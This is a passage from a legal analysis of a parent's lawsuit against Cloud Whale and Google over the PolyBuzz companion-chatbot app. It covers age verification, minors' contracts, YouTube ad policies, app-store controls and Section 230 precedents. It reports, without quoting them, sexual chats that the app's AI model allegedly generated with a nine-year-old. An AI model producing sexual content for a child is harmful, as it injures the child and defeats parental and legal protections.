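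If the girl entered her real birth date, Cloud Whale's defense is much weaker, because it had her age on file before the first message and could not blame the ambiguity of a role-play. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law, might also apply. The Federal Trade Commission's *COPPA* policy statement says that companies with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13 must first notify the parents and get their consent. Private citizens can't sue under COPPA, and no report says that Connelly is trying to. But her lawyers could argue that a company that followed the law would have contacted Connelly before the chats began. Some duties in California's chatbot law also depend on whether the operator knows that a user is a minor.

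If she claimed to be an adult, Cloud Whale can say that she misled it. California jurors can assign part of the fault to a nine-year-old, but they have to compare her with a reasonably careful child of the same age, and many such children would pick whatever birth year lets them in. The false date would also help Cloud Whale much less once she wrote that she was under 13. From then on the company had two conflicting statements about her age, and the cautious course was to restrict the account until someone had determined which was true. Cloud Whale could reply that people make up ages in role-play. A jury may not like that argument, since it implies that the app would continue a sexual scene with an adult pretending to be a child.

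If nobody asked her, as would be the case on the website, Cloud Whale can't rely on the age gate at all.

### Whether the terms can bind a nine-year-old

Apps' terms of use commonly send disputes to private arbitration or limit what the company has to pay. If PolyBuzz's terms include such clauses, Cloud Whale may try to enforce them and keep the case away from a jury. It would first have to show that the girl agreed to the terms. In California, that requires reasonably conspicuous notice and an action that signals consent, such as tapping a button.

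Even then, the terms would probably not bind her. Under California's Family Code, minors can enter into most contracts, but they can also cancel, or "disaffirm", them before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. This requires no special form, and filing a lawsuit that is plainly inconsistent with the contract can be enough. In *Berg v. Traylor* (2007), the California Court of Appeal let a child actor disaffirm a contract with his manager that his mother had signed when he was ten. The court also released him, but not his mother, from the arbitration award the manager had won.

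Some federal judges have limited this rule by refusing to let minors reject the terms they dislike while they keep using a website. That limit should not affect Connelly's daughter if she has stopped using PolyBuzz.

Cloud Whale's ban on minors makes its position worse, because the company would have to argue both that a nine-year-old had no permission to use the app and that she validly accepted its terms by using it. It also can't easily bind her through her mother, because nothing in the reports suggests that Connelly ever opened an account or agreed to anything.

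Even without a binding contract, Cloud Whale could still use the ban as evidence of whom it meant the app for. How much weight jurors give the ban will probably depend on what the company did to enforce it, and it counts against the company that its website still didn't ask users their age in November 2026.

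## Google's case and the path from advertisement to download

Judging by Google's published policies, its lawyers will probably argue that Cloud Whale's software wrote the messages and Google played no part in them. They can cite Google Play's 17-and-up label for PolyBuzz, Google's advertising rules against showing sexual material to children, and parental controls that can stop a child from installing an app. If something still went wrong, they can blame Cloud Whale, which built the app, and perhaps the settings on the phone.

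This is a better defense of the store than of the advertisement, because parents have a good deal of control over what happens when a child taps an install button but can't choose which ads YouTube shows her.

### What Google could argue

Google's instructions for developers require them to declare the target age group of any app they put on Google Play. Google can argue that it reasonably relied on that declaration and on the age rating. The store carries more than a million apps, and nobody can test in advance everything a chatbot might write. If Google were liable for messages that another company's software generated days after a download, it might have to monitor private chats inside other companies' apps or stop carrying chatbots. Many parents would object to the monitoring, and courts are wary of creating duties with such consequences. Google may also invoke Section 230, the federal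 law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

Google can also say that it gives parents plenty of help. Family Link, its app for supervising a child's account, lets them block apps, limit screen time and approve new downloads. In July, Google (2026) announced a wider release of a tool that lets parents share a child's age range with apps. The tool was already available in Brazil, and Google planned to extend it to Australia and Canada by mid-August and to everyone else later in the year. If the tool reached California before the girl installed PolyBuzz, Google can say that Cloud Whale should have used it to ask for her age range. Otherwise, Connelly can ask why American parents had to wait.

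Google can defend its handling of the advertisement without proving that its filters never fail, because any company that screens an enormous number of ads will let some bad ones through, however careful it is. *Exploration starts here*, a YouTube page for parents, warns that YouTube's systems "are not perfect and will make mistakes", although it is referring to videos, not ads. This argument would be persuasive if the ad the girl saw was a rare exception, but much less so if PolyBuzz's ads reached thousands of children. Google should be able to count how many children they reached.

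### The girl's YouTube account

In the United States, Google does not let a child under 13 open an ordinary account on her own. Google offers parents two options for YouTube, which it compares in *Understand your choices as a family*. YouTube Kids is a separate app with a smaller selection of videos. A supervised account gives the child a parent-managed version of regular YouTube with one of three content settings. The strictest roughly matches ratings for ages nine and up, the middle matches ratings for 13 and up, and the loosest allows most of YouTube except age-restricted videos.

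Barmann writes only of the girl's YouTube account, which fits a supervised account better than YouTube Kids. YouTube Kids would be the most embarrassing explanation for Google because, according to Google's *Ad protections for children and teens*, YouTube's policy team must approve every paid ad before it runs there.

Google's *Set up supervised kid accounts* describes two ways for parents to create a supervised account. If the child has her own phone or tablet, the parent first creates a Google account for her and links it to the parent's. On a parent's device, the parent can add a child's profile inside the YouTube app, and the child doesn't need a Google account. The family switches between the parent's and child's profiles on a "Who's Watching" page. Reporters could describe either as an account associated with a child under 13, but the difference matters at the app store.

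Many nine-year-olds have neither kind. They watch on a parent's account, without signing in, or on an account with a false birth date. Google could then say that it did not know a child was watching. The allegation, if accurate, seems to exclude a parent's ordinary account and signed-out viewing. A false birth date would fit only if Google had some other sign of the girl's age. Google does estimate users' ages, but its policy on those estimates refers to users who seem to be under 18, and an estimate that someone is under 18 does not show that she is nine.

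### Which advertisements she should have seen

YouTube is supposed to show only contextual ads on supervised accounts. According to Google's *How ads work on YouTube for supervised accounts*, it may choose ads based on the video the viewer is watching, her current search and her general location, such as her city or state. It may not base them on her past viewing or other personal data.

That makes Zaharoff's phrase "targeted ad" doubtful, at least in its usual sense. If Google followed its rules, its system did not choose the PolyBuzz ad based on data about this girl, though it could have chosen it based on the video she was watching. An advertiser that wants viewers of anime clips can reach many nine-year-olds without any data about them. A jury might call that targeting, but it wouldn't show that anyone aimed the ad at a child.

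Google's *Ad-serving protections for children* also restricts what ads shown to children can promote. The restricted categories include sexual and mature content, dating services, and romantic fiction, even if it only involves kissing. An ad for PolyBuzz should have fallen into at least one of them. Even a tame ad about a crush on a classmate would seem to count as romantic content.

The list does not mention companion chatbots. Its nearest category for chat covers adult services that connect users with strangers, and a chatbot is not a stranger in that sense. On supervised accounts, Google bars ads for video games whose industry rating makes them unsuitable for children under 13, but it has no equivalent rule for other apps. So a 17+ rating does not automatically keep such an app's ads away from children, and a person or program at Google has to recognize the app as sexual or romantic.

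A mislabelled ad could have been approved at this point. If Cloud Whale had submitted a cartoon of a smiling classmate, with nothing sexual in the picture or the text, a program that examined only the ad might have passed it as harmless. Google could then blame Cloud Whale for disguising its product, although Google already had the app's mature rating in its own store, and comparing the ad with that rating would presumably have taken little effort.

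#### Who chooses the audience

Advertisers on YouTube can target viewers of a certain age or particular kinds of videos. According to Google's *Age targeting and ads*, advertisers must restrict ads unsuitable for a general audience to adults, and only signed-in viewers whose birth dates make them at least 18 will see those ads. If Cloud Whale or Google had applied this rule to PolyBuzz, the ad would not have reached a supervised account or a signed-out viewer.

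Cloud Whale may have had limited control over where its ads ran. With Google's usual product for promoting apps, the developer supplies text, pictures, a budget and a few settings, and Google's software places the ads. If Cloud Whale used it, Connelly can argue that Google's system, more than the advertiser, put PolyBuzz in front of her daughter. Advertisers can also ask Google to hide their ads from signed-in children under 13, but a March 2025 copy of the help page on this option covers search, display and shopping ads and does not mention YouTube.

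Google also tells advertisers that its protections for children need no action from them. This makes it harder to argue that the developer was responsible, since Google took on those protections itself. California law can hold a company liable for carelessly performing a protective task it volunteered for, if someone relied on it or the carelessness increased the danger. YouTube tells parents that it turns off personalized ads for everyone under 18 and restricts more topics for children under 13. If Connelly chose a supervised account partly because of such promises, she has a decent answer to the claim that Google owed her daughter no duty.

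#### Other explanations for the ad

The rules are looser for an account with a teenager's birth date. Google still turns off personalized ads and restricts sensitive categories such as adult media, dating and adult chat rooms, according to its *Ad-serving protections for teens*. But Google's overview gives romantic content as an example of restricted content only for younger children. An innocent-looking romance ad might therefore have been allowed for a nine-year-old who had claimed to be 14.

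Google applies a shorter list of limits, described in its *Default Ads Treatment*, to people who are not signed in or whom its systems judge to be under 18. According to Search Engine Land, a trade publication, Google renamed that policy in June 2026 to make clear that the limits are temporary while it estimates a user's age, and also removed some categories. The month in which the ad ran may therefore matter if the viewer was not using a child's account.

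The "advertisement" might also have been a paid promotion inside a YouTube creator's own video, which a nine-year-old would reasonably call an ad. Creators often promote apps this way, and Google's advertising system does not select those promotions. In that case, Google would still have recommended or hosted the video, but Connelly's claim that it chose to show her daughter an ad would be much weaker.

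### What should have happened at the store

Tapping an app ad normally opens the app's page in Google Play. PolyBuzz's page carried the mature rating, which informs whoever is holding the phone but does not block access to the app. Google tells parents that the store is mostly the same for children as for adults.

In Family Link, a parent can choose the highest app rating her child may download, and the store should then refuse any app rated above it. She needs her own Google password to change the setting. The child may still find a blocked app's page through a search or a direct link, according to Google's help page on content restrictions. An ad could therefore have taken the girl to PolyBuzz's page even with the restriction on, but she should not have been able to install the app.

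The developer can also block minors from downloading its app. Google tells parents that a child who tries to download such an app gets an error message saying that the developer has restricted it for anyone under 18. The girl apparently got no such message. If she used an account that Google knew belonged to a child, Cloud Whale had probably not turned the block on, even though its own terms prohibited minors. That would hurt Cloud Whale's case and let Google blame the company.

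Google could have made the block compulsory, though, as it has for other apps. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025), dated October 30, required apps with dating or real-money gambling features to use it. Google's *Preview* (2026) extended the requirement, from August 26, 2026, to apps that connect random strangers and apps for anonymous chat. Companion chatbots are not on the list. Connelly's lawyers can argue that Google recognized the danger of a child meeting an adult stranger in a chat app, had a working block, and left it optional for an app that simulates much the same encounter.

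Google can reply that it made sense to deal with dating and anonymous chat first, because a real stranger can find out where a child lives and a chatbot can't. That is a fair reason for the order, but a less convincing one for leaving out a chatbot app with sexual categories, because adding a type of app to an existing list should not take much work.

PolyBuzz may not have belonged in Google's app store. Google's 2023 rules for AI apps included apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying" among their examples of problematic content, according to The Verge Today (2023). PolyBuzz's paid "Passion model" seems to fit that description. Google could answer that the app as a whole has a wider purpose, since it also offers horror, fantasy and anime characters. But if Google classed PolyBuzz as general entertainment, that might also explain why its advertising system accepted the ad.

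### When a parent must approve the download

Google's Family Link lets a parent require approval for all content, paid content only, in-app purchases only, or nothing, according to Google's help page on purchase approvals. If the parent has chosen all content, a child who taps "install" on a free app must send the parent a request or hand over the phone so the parent can enter a password. A free app such as PolyBuzz installs without any request if the parent has chosen paid content only.

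Google's help page doesn't give the default setting for a new child's account. A reviewer for Android Police (2021) set up an account for an invented six-year-old, used it on a Pixel 3 phone for a week, and found that children under 13 had much stricter limits by default. Google may have changed the defaults in the five years since. If a new account still requires approval for every app, an installation without approval means that someone loosened the setting, the system failed, or the girl used a different account.

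The store also makes an exception for apps that a parent has installed or approved before. If Connelly or another adult in the family had once approved PolyBuzz, perhaps without knowing what it was, the store would not have asked again. The reports contain no evidence of this, but Google's lawyers will check.

A shared phone or tablet could explain both the ad and the download. Suppose the girl had a child's profile in the YouTube app on her mother's phone and no Google account of her own. The profile would have identified her to YouTube as a child. When she tapped the ad, Google Play presumably opened under her mother's account, the only one available. It would then have treated the download as an adult's and required no approval. This fits the reported facts well, since the ad appeared on an account linked to a child under 13 and nothing blocked the download.

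On that version of events, Google has a good defense for the download but a poor one for the ad. It can argue that Connelly could have set a PIN and restrictions on the device. She can reply that Google designed the child's profile for this kind of sharing, so it should have foreseen that an ad could lead a child from the supervised part of the phone to an unsupervised store. Google could have prevented this by requiring a parent's password whenever an ad in a child's profile opens the store.

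Proof of age at the store would have had the same limitation. Shortly before several states' laws on such checks were due to take effect, Google began asking some users to prove they were 18 before downloading certain apps, using an ID, a selfie or a credit card, according to PocketGamer.biz. If Connelly had already passed such a check on her phone, her daughter might still have been able to download the app.

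### The privacy settlements

Google has twice agreed to pay over its treatment of children on YouTube. In 2019 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general for $170 million and agreed to change its data policies (The Desk, 2025). The authorities had alleged that YouTube collected data from viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent and used it to choose ads. Critics thought the penalty was too small for a company of Google's size.

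In August 2025, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $30 million to settle a private class action over similar conduct. The plaintiffs said the companies had collected children's data for targeted ads without consent, violating COPPA and state privacy laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Google, YouTube to Pay $30M to Resolve Children's Privacy Lawsuit* (2025). The proposed settlement covered American children who were under 13 when they watched YouTube between July 1, 2013, and April 1, 2020. The families had been in court since 2019 and were on their seventh amended complaint, which Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit relating to Google's collection of children's personal data on YouTube* summarizes.

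Both cases were about children's privacy, not unsuitable ads. Tracking a child's viewing to show her an ad for a doll may break privacy law, while showing a PolyBuzz ad beside a cartoon, without using any data about the viewer, might not break any. So the settlements are not evidence that Google habitually advertised adult products to children, and a judge may well keep them from the jury for that reason.

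After 2019, Google could hardly claim to be surprised that many young children watched YouTube. It also had to build systems that treat them differently. YouTube can't turn off personalized ads for a supervised account unless its advertising software receives some signal that the account belongs to a child. If the girl was using such an account, Google would struggle to argue that its advertising system had no access to her age.

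One ruling in the class action might help Google. Judge Susan van Keulen let the privacy claims against Google continue, finding that the families had adequately alleged "highly offensive conduct". But she declined to hold the owners of popular channels, such as Hasbro and DreamWorks, responsible for that conduct, Courthouse News reported. Google could argue by analogy that a company should not be held responsible for another's wrongdoing just because the two do business together. That argument may help Google with the chats, but not with the choice of ad, which was Google's own conduct.

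### Tests with children's accounts

Outsiders have published little about how well these protections work. No independent test seems to have measured how often ads for adult apps reach supervised YouTube accounts, or how often a child's account can install such apps. The 2021 product review that used an invented six-year-old for a week covered one phone and measured neither rate.

The closest comparison is a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the Family section of Google Play (Consumer Federation of America, 2019). The federation reported a review of apps in that section and said some were not appropriate for children. It argued that Google was misleading parents, who had to rely on its categories and age ratings because the store was so large. Google had presented those apps as suitable for families, whereas it labelled PolyBuzz for users 17 and up. The complaint supports the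 idea that parents trust Google's labels, but it offers little evidence about whether a child can get past a correct one.

Connelly's lawyers could hire an expert to set up several dozen supervised accounts, some on children's devices and some on shared ones, play videos that nine-year-olds watch, and count the ads for apps rated 17 and up. The expert would then try to install each app under every approval setting. A high count would make it hard for Google to call the PolyBuzz ad a rare mistake. A count of zero would help Google somewhat, but Google may have changed its filters since the girl saw the ad.

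### What Google's records could show

Google's records are better evidence than any test because they should show what happened to this girl. The account records should contain the birth date, the type of account, the date a parent set it up, and any later changes to the approval settings or content restrictions. The dates matter because a mother who turned on supervision after reading the chat logs would have an account associated with a child today, but might not have had one when the ad ran.

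The advertising logs should show whether YouTube served a PolyBuzz ad to that account, with which video, and whether the system had marked the viewer as a child. The campaign file should show what audience Cloud Whale asked for, how it described the app, and whether a person or only a program reviewed the ad. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, has reported that YouTube was adding prompts that appear when someone using a supervised account clicks on an ad. If the girl saw one, the logs may show that she tapped past it.

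If these records show that Google's software had marked the girl as a child and served the ad anyway, that may be enough for Connelly to prove negligence, even if no employee looked at the account. To get punitive damages, she will need more, such as emails showing that managers knew adult ads were reaching children and did nothing to stop it.

The store's records should show which Google account and device installed PolyBuzz, when, and whether approval was requested. If the app was installed a minute after a tap on the ad, the link is hard to dispute. If it was installed a week later, or from a search for its name, the girl may have heard about PolyBuzz somewhere else.

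Companies delete or anonymize old logs on a schedule, so Connelly's lawyers will want Google to confirm quickly that it has kept these. In the meantime, Connelly may be able to find out herself whose account was used to download PolyBuzz. Google Play lists the apps an account has installed, so if PolyBuzz appears on her list and not on that of any account of her daughter's, the girl probably used her mother's account.

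## Whether federal law shields Google

Google may never have to hand over those records. If a judge decides early that Section 230 covers the claims against Google, those claims end before discovery, however careless the company was. Google has won several suits over its app store this way. But courts have limited the law's protection, and it may not cover a claim about how Google handled a child's age.

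### The sentence and the test

The key sentence of Section 230 bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider." A companion provision blocks state-law claims that conflict with this rule, and all of Connelly's reported claims arise under state law.

Congress passed the law in 1996 to undo a New York court's ruling, as Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) explains in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Traditionally, a publisher could be liable for anything it printed, while a bookshop was usually liable only if it knew or should have known that a book was unlawful. In 1995 the New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's libelous message because Prodigy had removed other messages as offensive,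 which meant that a company could protect itself by removing nothing. Congress wanted the internet to grow and wanted companies to be able to remove offensive messages without becoming liable for those they missed.

The Ninth Circuit set out a three-part test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). The defendant must run an online service, the plaintiff's claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the content must come from someone else. Judges apply the test to each claim separately, and the defendant must prove that it meets the test.

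YouTube and Google Play are online services. Cloud Whale made the app and presumably the advertisement, so the content probably came from someone other than Google. The remaining question is whether Connelly's claims treat Google as a publisher. To answer it, judges consider whether the duty the company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher, and whether fulfilling that duty would require it to monitor other people's content.

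In *Barnes*, a man posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend with nude photographs, and Yahoo promised to take them down but didn't. Her negligence claim failed because removing content is something publishers do, but her claim over the broken promise survived because that duty came from the promise. The ruling weakens one of Connelly's better arguments, that Google volunteered to protect children from unsuitable ads and did it carelessly, because the negligence claim that failed against Yahoo was of the same type.

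However, Connelly is suing in a state court, which doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of Section 230, though it may find it persuasive. The judge must follow the California Supreme Court and, unless they conflict with one another, the published decisions of the state's appeal courts. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the state supreme court held that Section 230 protected a woman who reposted an article online despite a warning that it was false. So if parents had complained to Google about PolyBuzz, their complaints would help prove that Google was careless but would not by themselves remove its protection under Section 230.

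### Distributing the app

The closest precedent for Google is the Northern District of California's *Ginsberg v. Google Inc.* (2022). Marc Ginsberg, a former American ambassador to Morocco, sued Google for keeping the messaging app Telegram in its store. He said extremists used Telegram to incite violence against Jews, that Google's rules for developers banned such apps, and that he lived in fear as a result. He claimed negligent infliction of emotional distress, and he and an organization he founded claimed unfair business practices.

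Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the case for good. She held that the claims were based on Google's decision not to exclude an app, which is a publisher's decision. Ginsberg said he was suing over Google's failure to enforce its own rules, but she found this no different from the failed negligence claim against Yahoo. Other people had made both Telegram and the hate speech on it. She added that, even without Section 230, Google owed Ginsberg no duty and the link between the store and his distress was too weak.

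The same reasoning would probably defeat a claim that Google should have removed PolyBuzz from its store, even if the app broke Google's rules on sexual content. But Freeman noted that Ginsberg had not brought a product liability claim and did not say he had downloaded Telegram, or any other app, from Google Play. Connelly has brought such a claim, and her daughter allegedly downloaded PolyBuzz from Google Play.

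Google has won other cases over its store. Proskauer's *Mobile App Platform Entitled to CDA Immunity Over State Law Claims* (2021) describes the dismissal of a class action over games with "loot boxes", paid packages with random contents. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of advertising its store as safe while it carried apps for cryptocurrency scams, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Both courts let the plaintiffs amend their complaints. The second ruling suggests that Google's general assurances about safety won't do much to support Connelly's case.

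#### The casino apps

Litigation over simulated casino apps has gone less well for Google. Players began suing Apple, Google and Meta in late 2020 over apps that imitate slot machines and card games. The apps sell virtual chips that players can't exchange for money, and Google allegedly keeps 30% of each sale. In 2022, Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California held in *In re Apple Inc. App Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* that Section 230 barred the players from suing over the promotion of the apps in the stores or the advertising tools the companies gave developers, but not over the processing of payments.

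The Ninth Circuit sent the case back on procedural grounds in 2024, and the players then based all their claims on the payments. Davila again refused to apply Section 230 in September 2025. In its appeal brief, Google (2026) quotes him as calling payment processing "a generic business activity", like hiring workers or paying taxes. He said the companies could leave the payments to outside firms and so avoid liability "without so much as glancing at any app's content". But he dismissed most of the players' claims for other reasons, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reported.

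In its appeal in the casino-style games case, Google argues that a company that distributes apps for money is a publisher, because the common law treated booksellers and newsstands as publishers. It also argues that the shield applies whenever a claim would force it to monitor other people's content, even if the duty has nothing to do with publishing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supports the players, argues that the shield applies only if the claim would force monitoring and the duty also concerns publishing. Judge Nelson showed some sympathy for the narrower reading in *Calise*, where he wrote separately to urge his court to reconsider its rule on monitoring. EPIC's case page, *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation*, lists briefs up to July 2026 and no decision.

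Connelly's daughter apparently paid nothing, so the ruling on payments doesn't directly apply to her case, and the 2022 ruling on promotion and advertising tools is against her. But her lawyers can use Davila's reasoning to frame their claims, by looking for precautions that Google could have taken without examining what any app contained.

#### Suing over the store's design

Such precautions matter because of *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit let the parents of two boys killed in a high-speed car crash sue Snap for negligent design. The boys had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Many users tried to reach 100 miles per hour with it, and some believed that Snapchat would reward them. The court held that Snap's duty to make a reasonably safe product was independent of its role in publishing what users posted.

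Connelly could make a similar claim about the route from YouTube to the store. Google could ask for a parent's password there without examining any app. It could also stop children's accounts from installing apps rated 17 and up, using only the app's rating and the age on the account.

Google could object that comparing ratings is a form of monitoring. In its casino brief, Google discusses *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect a rental site that had to check properties against a city's list of licensed homes. Google says that checking a government list is different from monitoring content. PolyBuzz's age rating is not a government list, but Google already had it on file.

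A plaintiff can't avoid Section 230 simply by calling something a design defect. In 2019 a 15-year-old Canadian boy joined Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, by claiming to be over 18, which the app didn't verify. Over four days it matched him with four men, and he alleged that each of them raped him. Three later received criminal sentences. He sued Grindr for defective design, negligence and failure to warn, among other things. In *Doe v. Grindr Inc.* (2025), Judge Sandra Ikuta held that Section 230 barred all of these claims because, to fulfill the duties he described, Grindr would have had to monitor its users' content and keep adults' messages from reaching minors.

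Ikuta distinguished *Lemmon*, reasoning that Grindr's matching features had no purpose apart from helping users communicate. She also rejected the claim over missing warnings, because Grindr knew only of a general possibility of harm. The boy's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but it declined in October 2025, according to its docket for *John Doe, Petitioner v. Grindr Inc., et al.* (2025). The denial left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

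Google will argue that an install button, like a matching feature, only delivers what others have made. Connelly can answer that Grindr had a false age for the boy, while Google allegedly had an account that identified her daughter as a child. That difference is real but may not be enough, because Ikuta didn't rely on the false age when she rejected the boy's design claims. Connelly's safest argument is that the precautions she wants would not require Google to monitor anything.

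Her strongest precedent on the store is still the exploding-battery case, in which a state appeal court refused to apply Section 230 to Amazon's role as a distributor. That ruling is harder for the trial judge to ignore than a federal decision. Google's obvious reply is that a battery isn't information, whereas an app consists entirely of code, text and pictures. Freeman and Davila both treated apps as content provided by others. No published California appeal decision seems to address whether the battery ruling covers a downloaded app, so Connelly's case could be the first to settle the question.

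### Showing the advertisement

*Calise*, the Ninth Circuit's leading decision on online ads, is a bigger problem for Connelly. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her toddler through a Facebook ad and received something completely different. Christopher Calise paid for a car engine kit that never arrived. They alleged that Meta courted Chinese advertisers despite knowing that nearly 30% of their ads broke its rules, and that it told employees to ignore violations. According to the complaint, scammers used Meta's targeting to reach its more vulnerable users.

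The judges still held that Section 230 barred the negligence claim, because the alleged duty came from Meta's role as a publisher of ads and Meta had not materially contributed to what the ads said. If a judge reads Connelly's negligence claim as a complaint that Google failed to screen out a bad ad, it looks much like the failed claim against Meta.

Calise and Groschen's contract claims survived because Meta had promised to act against harmful content. *CDA Doesn't Bar Breach of Contract Claims*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quotes the court's explanation that "it is not enough" for a claim to stem from third-party content. When the case returned to the trial judge, he dismissed a claim for negligent failure to warn but kept the contract claims (Atkins, 2025, *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads*). He found that Meta had made "unambiguous and well-defined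 promises", according to Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), which supports the users in Meta's latest appeal.

The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* that the Ninth Circuit's focus on duties has opened the way to liability for other people's ads, and that "Section 230 may never recover."

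Connelly could try the same approach because YouTube tells parents fairly precisely which ads it keeps off children's accounts, whereas Ikuta found Grindr's reference to a "safe and secure environment" too general to enforce. But Connelly would need to show that Google's statements were part of a contract with her or her daughter. She also wants damages for emotional distress, which California law generally doesn't allow in contract cases.

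#### When the company chooses a child as the audience

Connelly's lawyers have a better argument if Google aimed the ad at a child. The same ad might be lawful if shown to an adult. Cloud Whale supplied the words and pictures, but the information that the viewer was a child came from Google's own records. If Google's system used that information to select the child, Connelly can say that she is suing over Google's choice of viewer and would have no complaint if an adult had seen the ad.

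A California appeal court accepted a related argument in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023). Samantha Liapes alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The court let her claim go ahead and held that Section 230 didn't protect Facebook on the facts she alleged. Facebook had built the tools that sorted people by age and sex, and its own system used those traits to decide who saw the ads. A Los Angeles judge would have to take this decision seriously.

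The federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves, after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar the claims based on it.

Google replies that publishers have always chosen their audiences. Toymakers advertise in children's comics because children read them, and that doesn't make a comic's owner the author of the ads. The Ninth Circuit has largely agreed. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died from tainted drugs he had bought from another user of a website whose algorithms recommended discussion groups. The court treated the recommendations as neutral tools for spreading other people's content. Ikuta relied on that case even though Grindr had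 used location data to match a boy with adults. In *Calise*, the negligence claim failed even though that case also involved targeted ads. In June 2026 Meta was opposing a request by two women that the full Ninth Circuit rehear their suit over the role of Facebook's algorithms in the violence against Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

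Google would probably win this argument in federal court. In state court, Connelly has a reasonable chance because of *Liapes*, but that case is not a perfect match for hers. The alleged wrong in *Liapes* was sorting customers by age and sex, whatever the ads contained. Connelly's complaint depends partly on what was advertised, since showing a nine-year-old an ad for crayons would not be objectionable.

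The facts may also work against her. If YouTube followed its own rules for supervised accounts, Google didn't use the girl's age to target her with the ad but failed to use it to block the ad, and a judge may see that as ordinary careless publishing. Her lawyers would then do better to argue that Google had both the girl's age and the app's rating and could have compared them without reviewing the ad.

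#### If Google helped make the ad

Google would lose the shield for any part of the ad that it created or developed. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit over fraudulent stock ads on Meta's services because the investors had adequately alleged that scammers used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). A suit over similar ads failed, at least for now, because the plaintiffs did not allege that Meta had co-created them, according to Eslinger's *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (2026).

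Google offers advertisers AI tools too. If one of them turned PolyBuzz's store page into a cartoon ad about a classmate, Google would struggle to argue that the ad came entirely from someone else. But Connelly would still need to show that Google's contribution made the ad unsuitable, and only cropping a picture wouldn't be enough.

### Text that Cloud Whale's model wrote

Cloud Whale will find it much harder to use Section 230. Ikuta repeats the rule that a company is not protected for content it "created or developed in whole or in part". Cloud Whale's own software generated the messages that Connelly's daughter read.

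Cloud Whale's best argument would be that users create most of PolyBuzz's characters. If another user wrote the "classmate" and made him inclined to talk about sex, Cloud Whale could say that its model only followed that user's instructions, and that the girl's own messages also shaped the replies. This might protect the company for displaying the character's public description, which the user wrote, but it is a poor defense of the chat. A short description doesn't contain the hundreds of sentences that follow, and the phrase "in part" means that Cloud Whale can be responsible even if a user contributed.

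The company could also call its model a neutral tool, like the recommendations in *Dyroff*. But those recommendations pointed users to things other people had written, while a language model produces new text. No appeals court seems to have ruled on this point. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, although judges don't have to accept their view. When Character.AI asked a judge to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit, it relied on the First Amendment and did not raise Section 230.

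None of this weakens Google's own defense. Even if the sexual messages count as Cloud Whale's content, they are still someone else's content for Google.

### What changed in 2026

Congress does not seem to have changed the key sentence this year. In August, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) described reform and repeal as only talk and argued that the courts were the ones weakening the law. In 2018, Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking claims. The boy who sued Grindr tried to use it but failed because he hadn't plausibly alleged that the company knowingly took part in trafficking or knowingly benefited from it. No report suggests that Connelly is making such a claim.

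In the federal litigation over social media addiction, a judge denied Meta protection under Section 230, and Meta tried to appeal immediately. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear the appeal at that stage and described Section 230 as a defense to liability rather than immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. About 2,400 suits could therefore continue, but the court did not decide how Section 230 applies to them, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

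Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticizes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. She argues that services without Meta's money will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 should have ended, and will remove users' lawful speech to avoid them. Her concern about small services is reasonable, but Google can afford a long lawsuit.

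The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but their rule is similar. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss there generally can't appeal until the case is over. It can ask an appeal court to step in early, but such requests usually fail. If the trial judge rejects Google's defense at the start, Google will probably face discovery before any higher court considers that defense.

### What a ruling would turn on

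The wording of the complaint could decide whether the case survives a motion to dismiss. Since Section 230 is a defense, Google can win the motion on that ground only if the complaint itself shows that the law applies. Connelly's lawyers would help Google if they alleged that it should have reviewed PolyBuzz more carefully or banned it. They would have a better chance if they alleged that Google knew an account belonged to a child but let it receive an ad for PolyBuzz and then install the app, which Google's own store rated 17 and up.

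The judge could also dismiss some claims and let others proceed, because each needs its own analysis. The product liability claim might survive under the Amazon ruling while part of the negligence claim fails, or the claim over the download might continue without the one over the ad. Even a partial win for the family would open Google's records to discovery.

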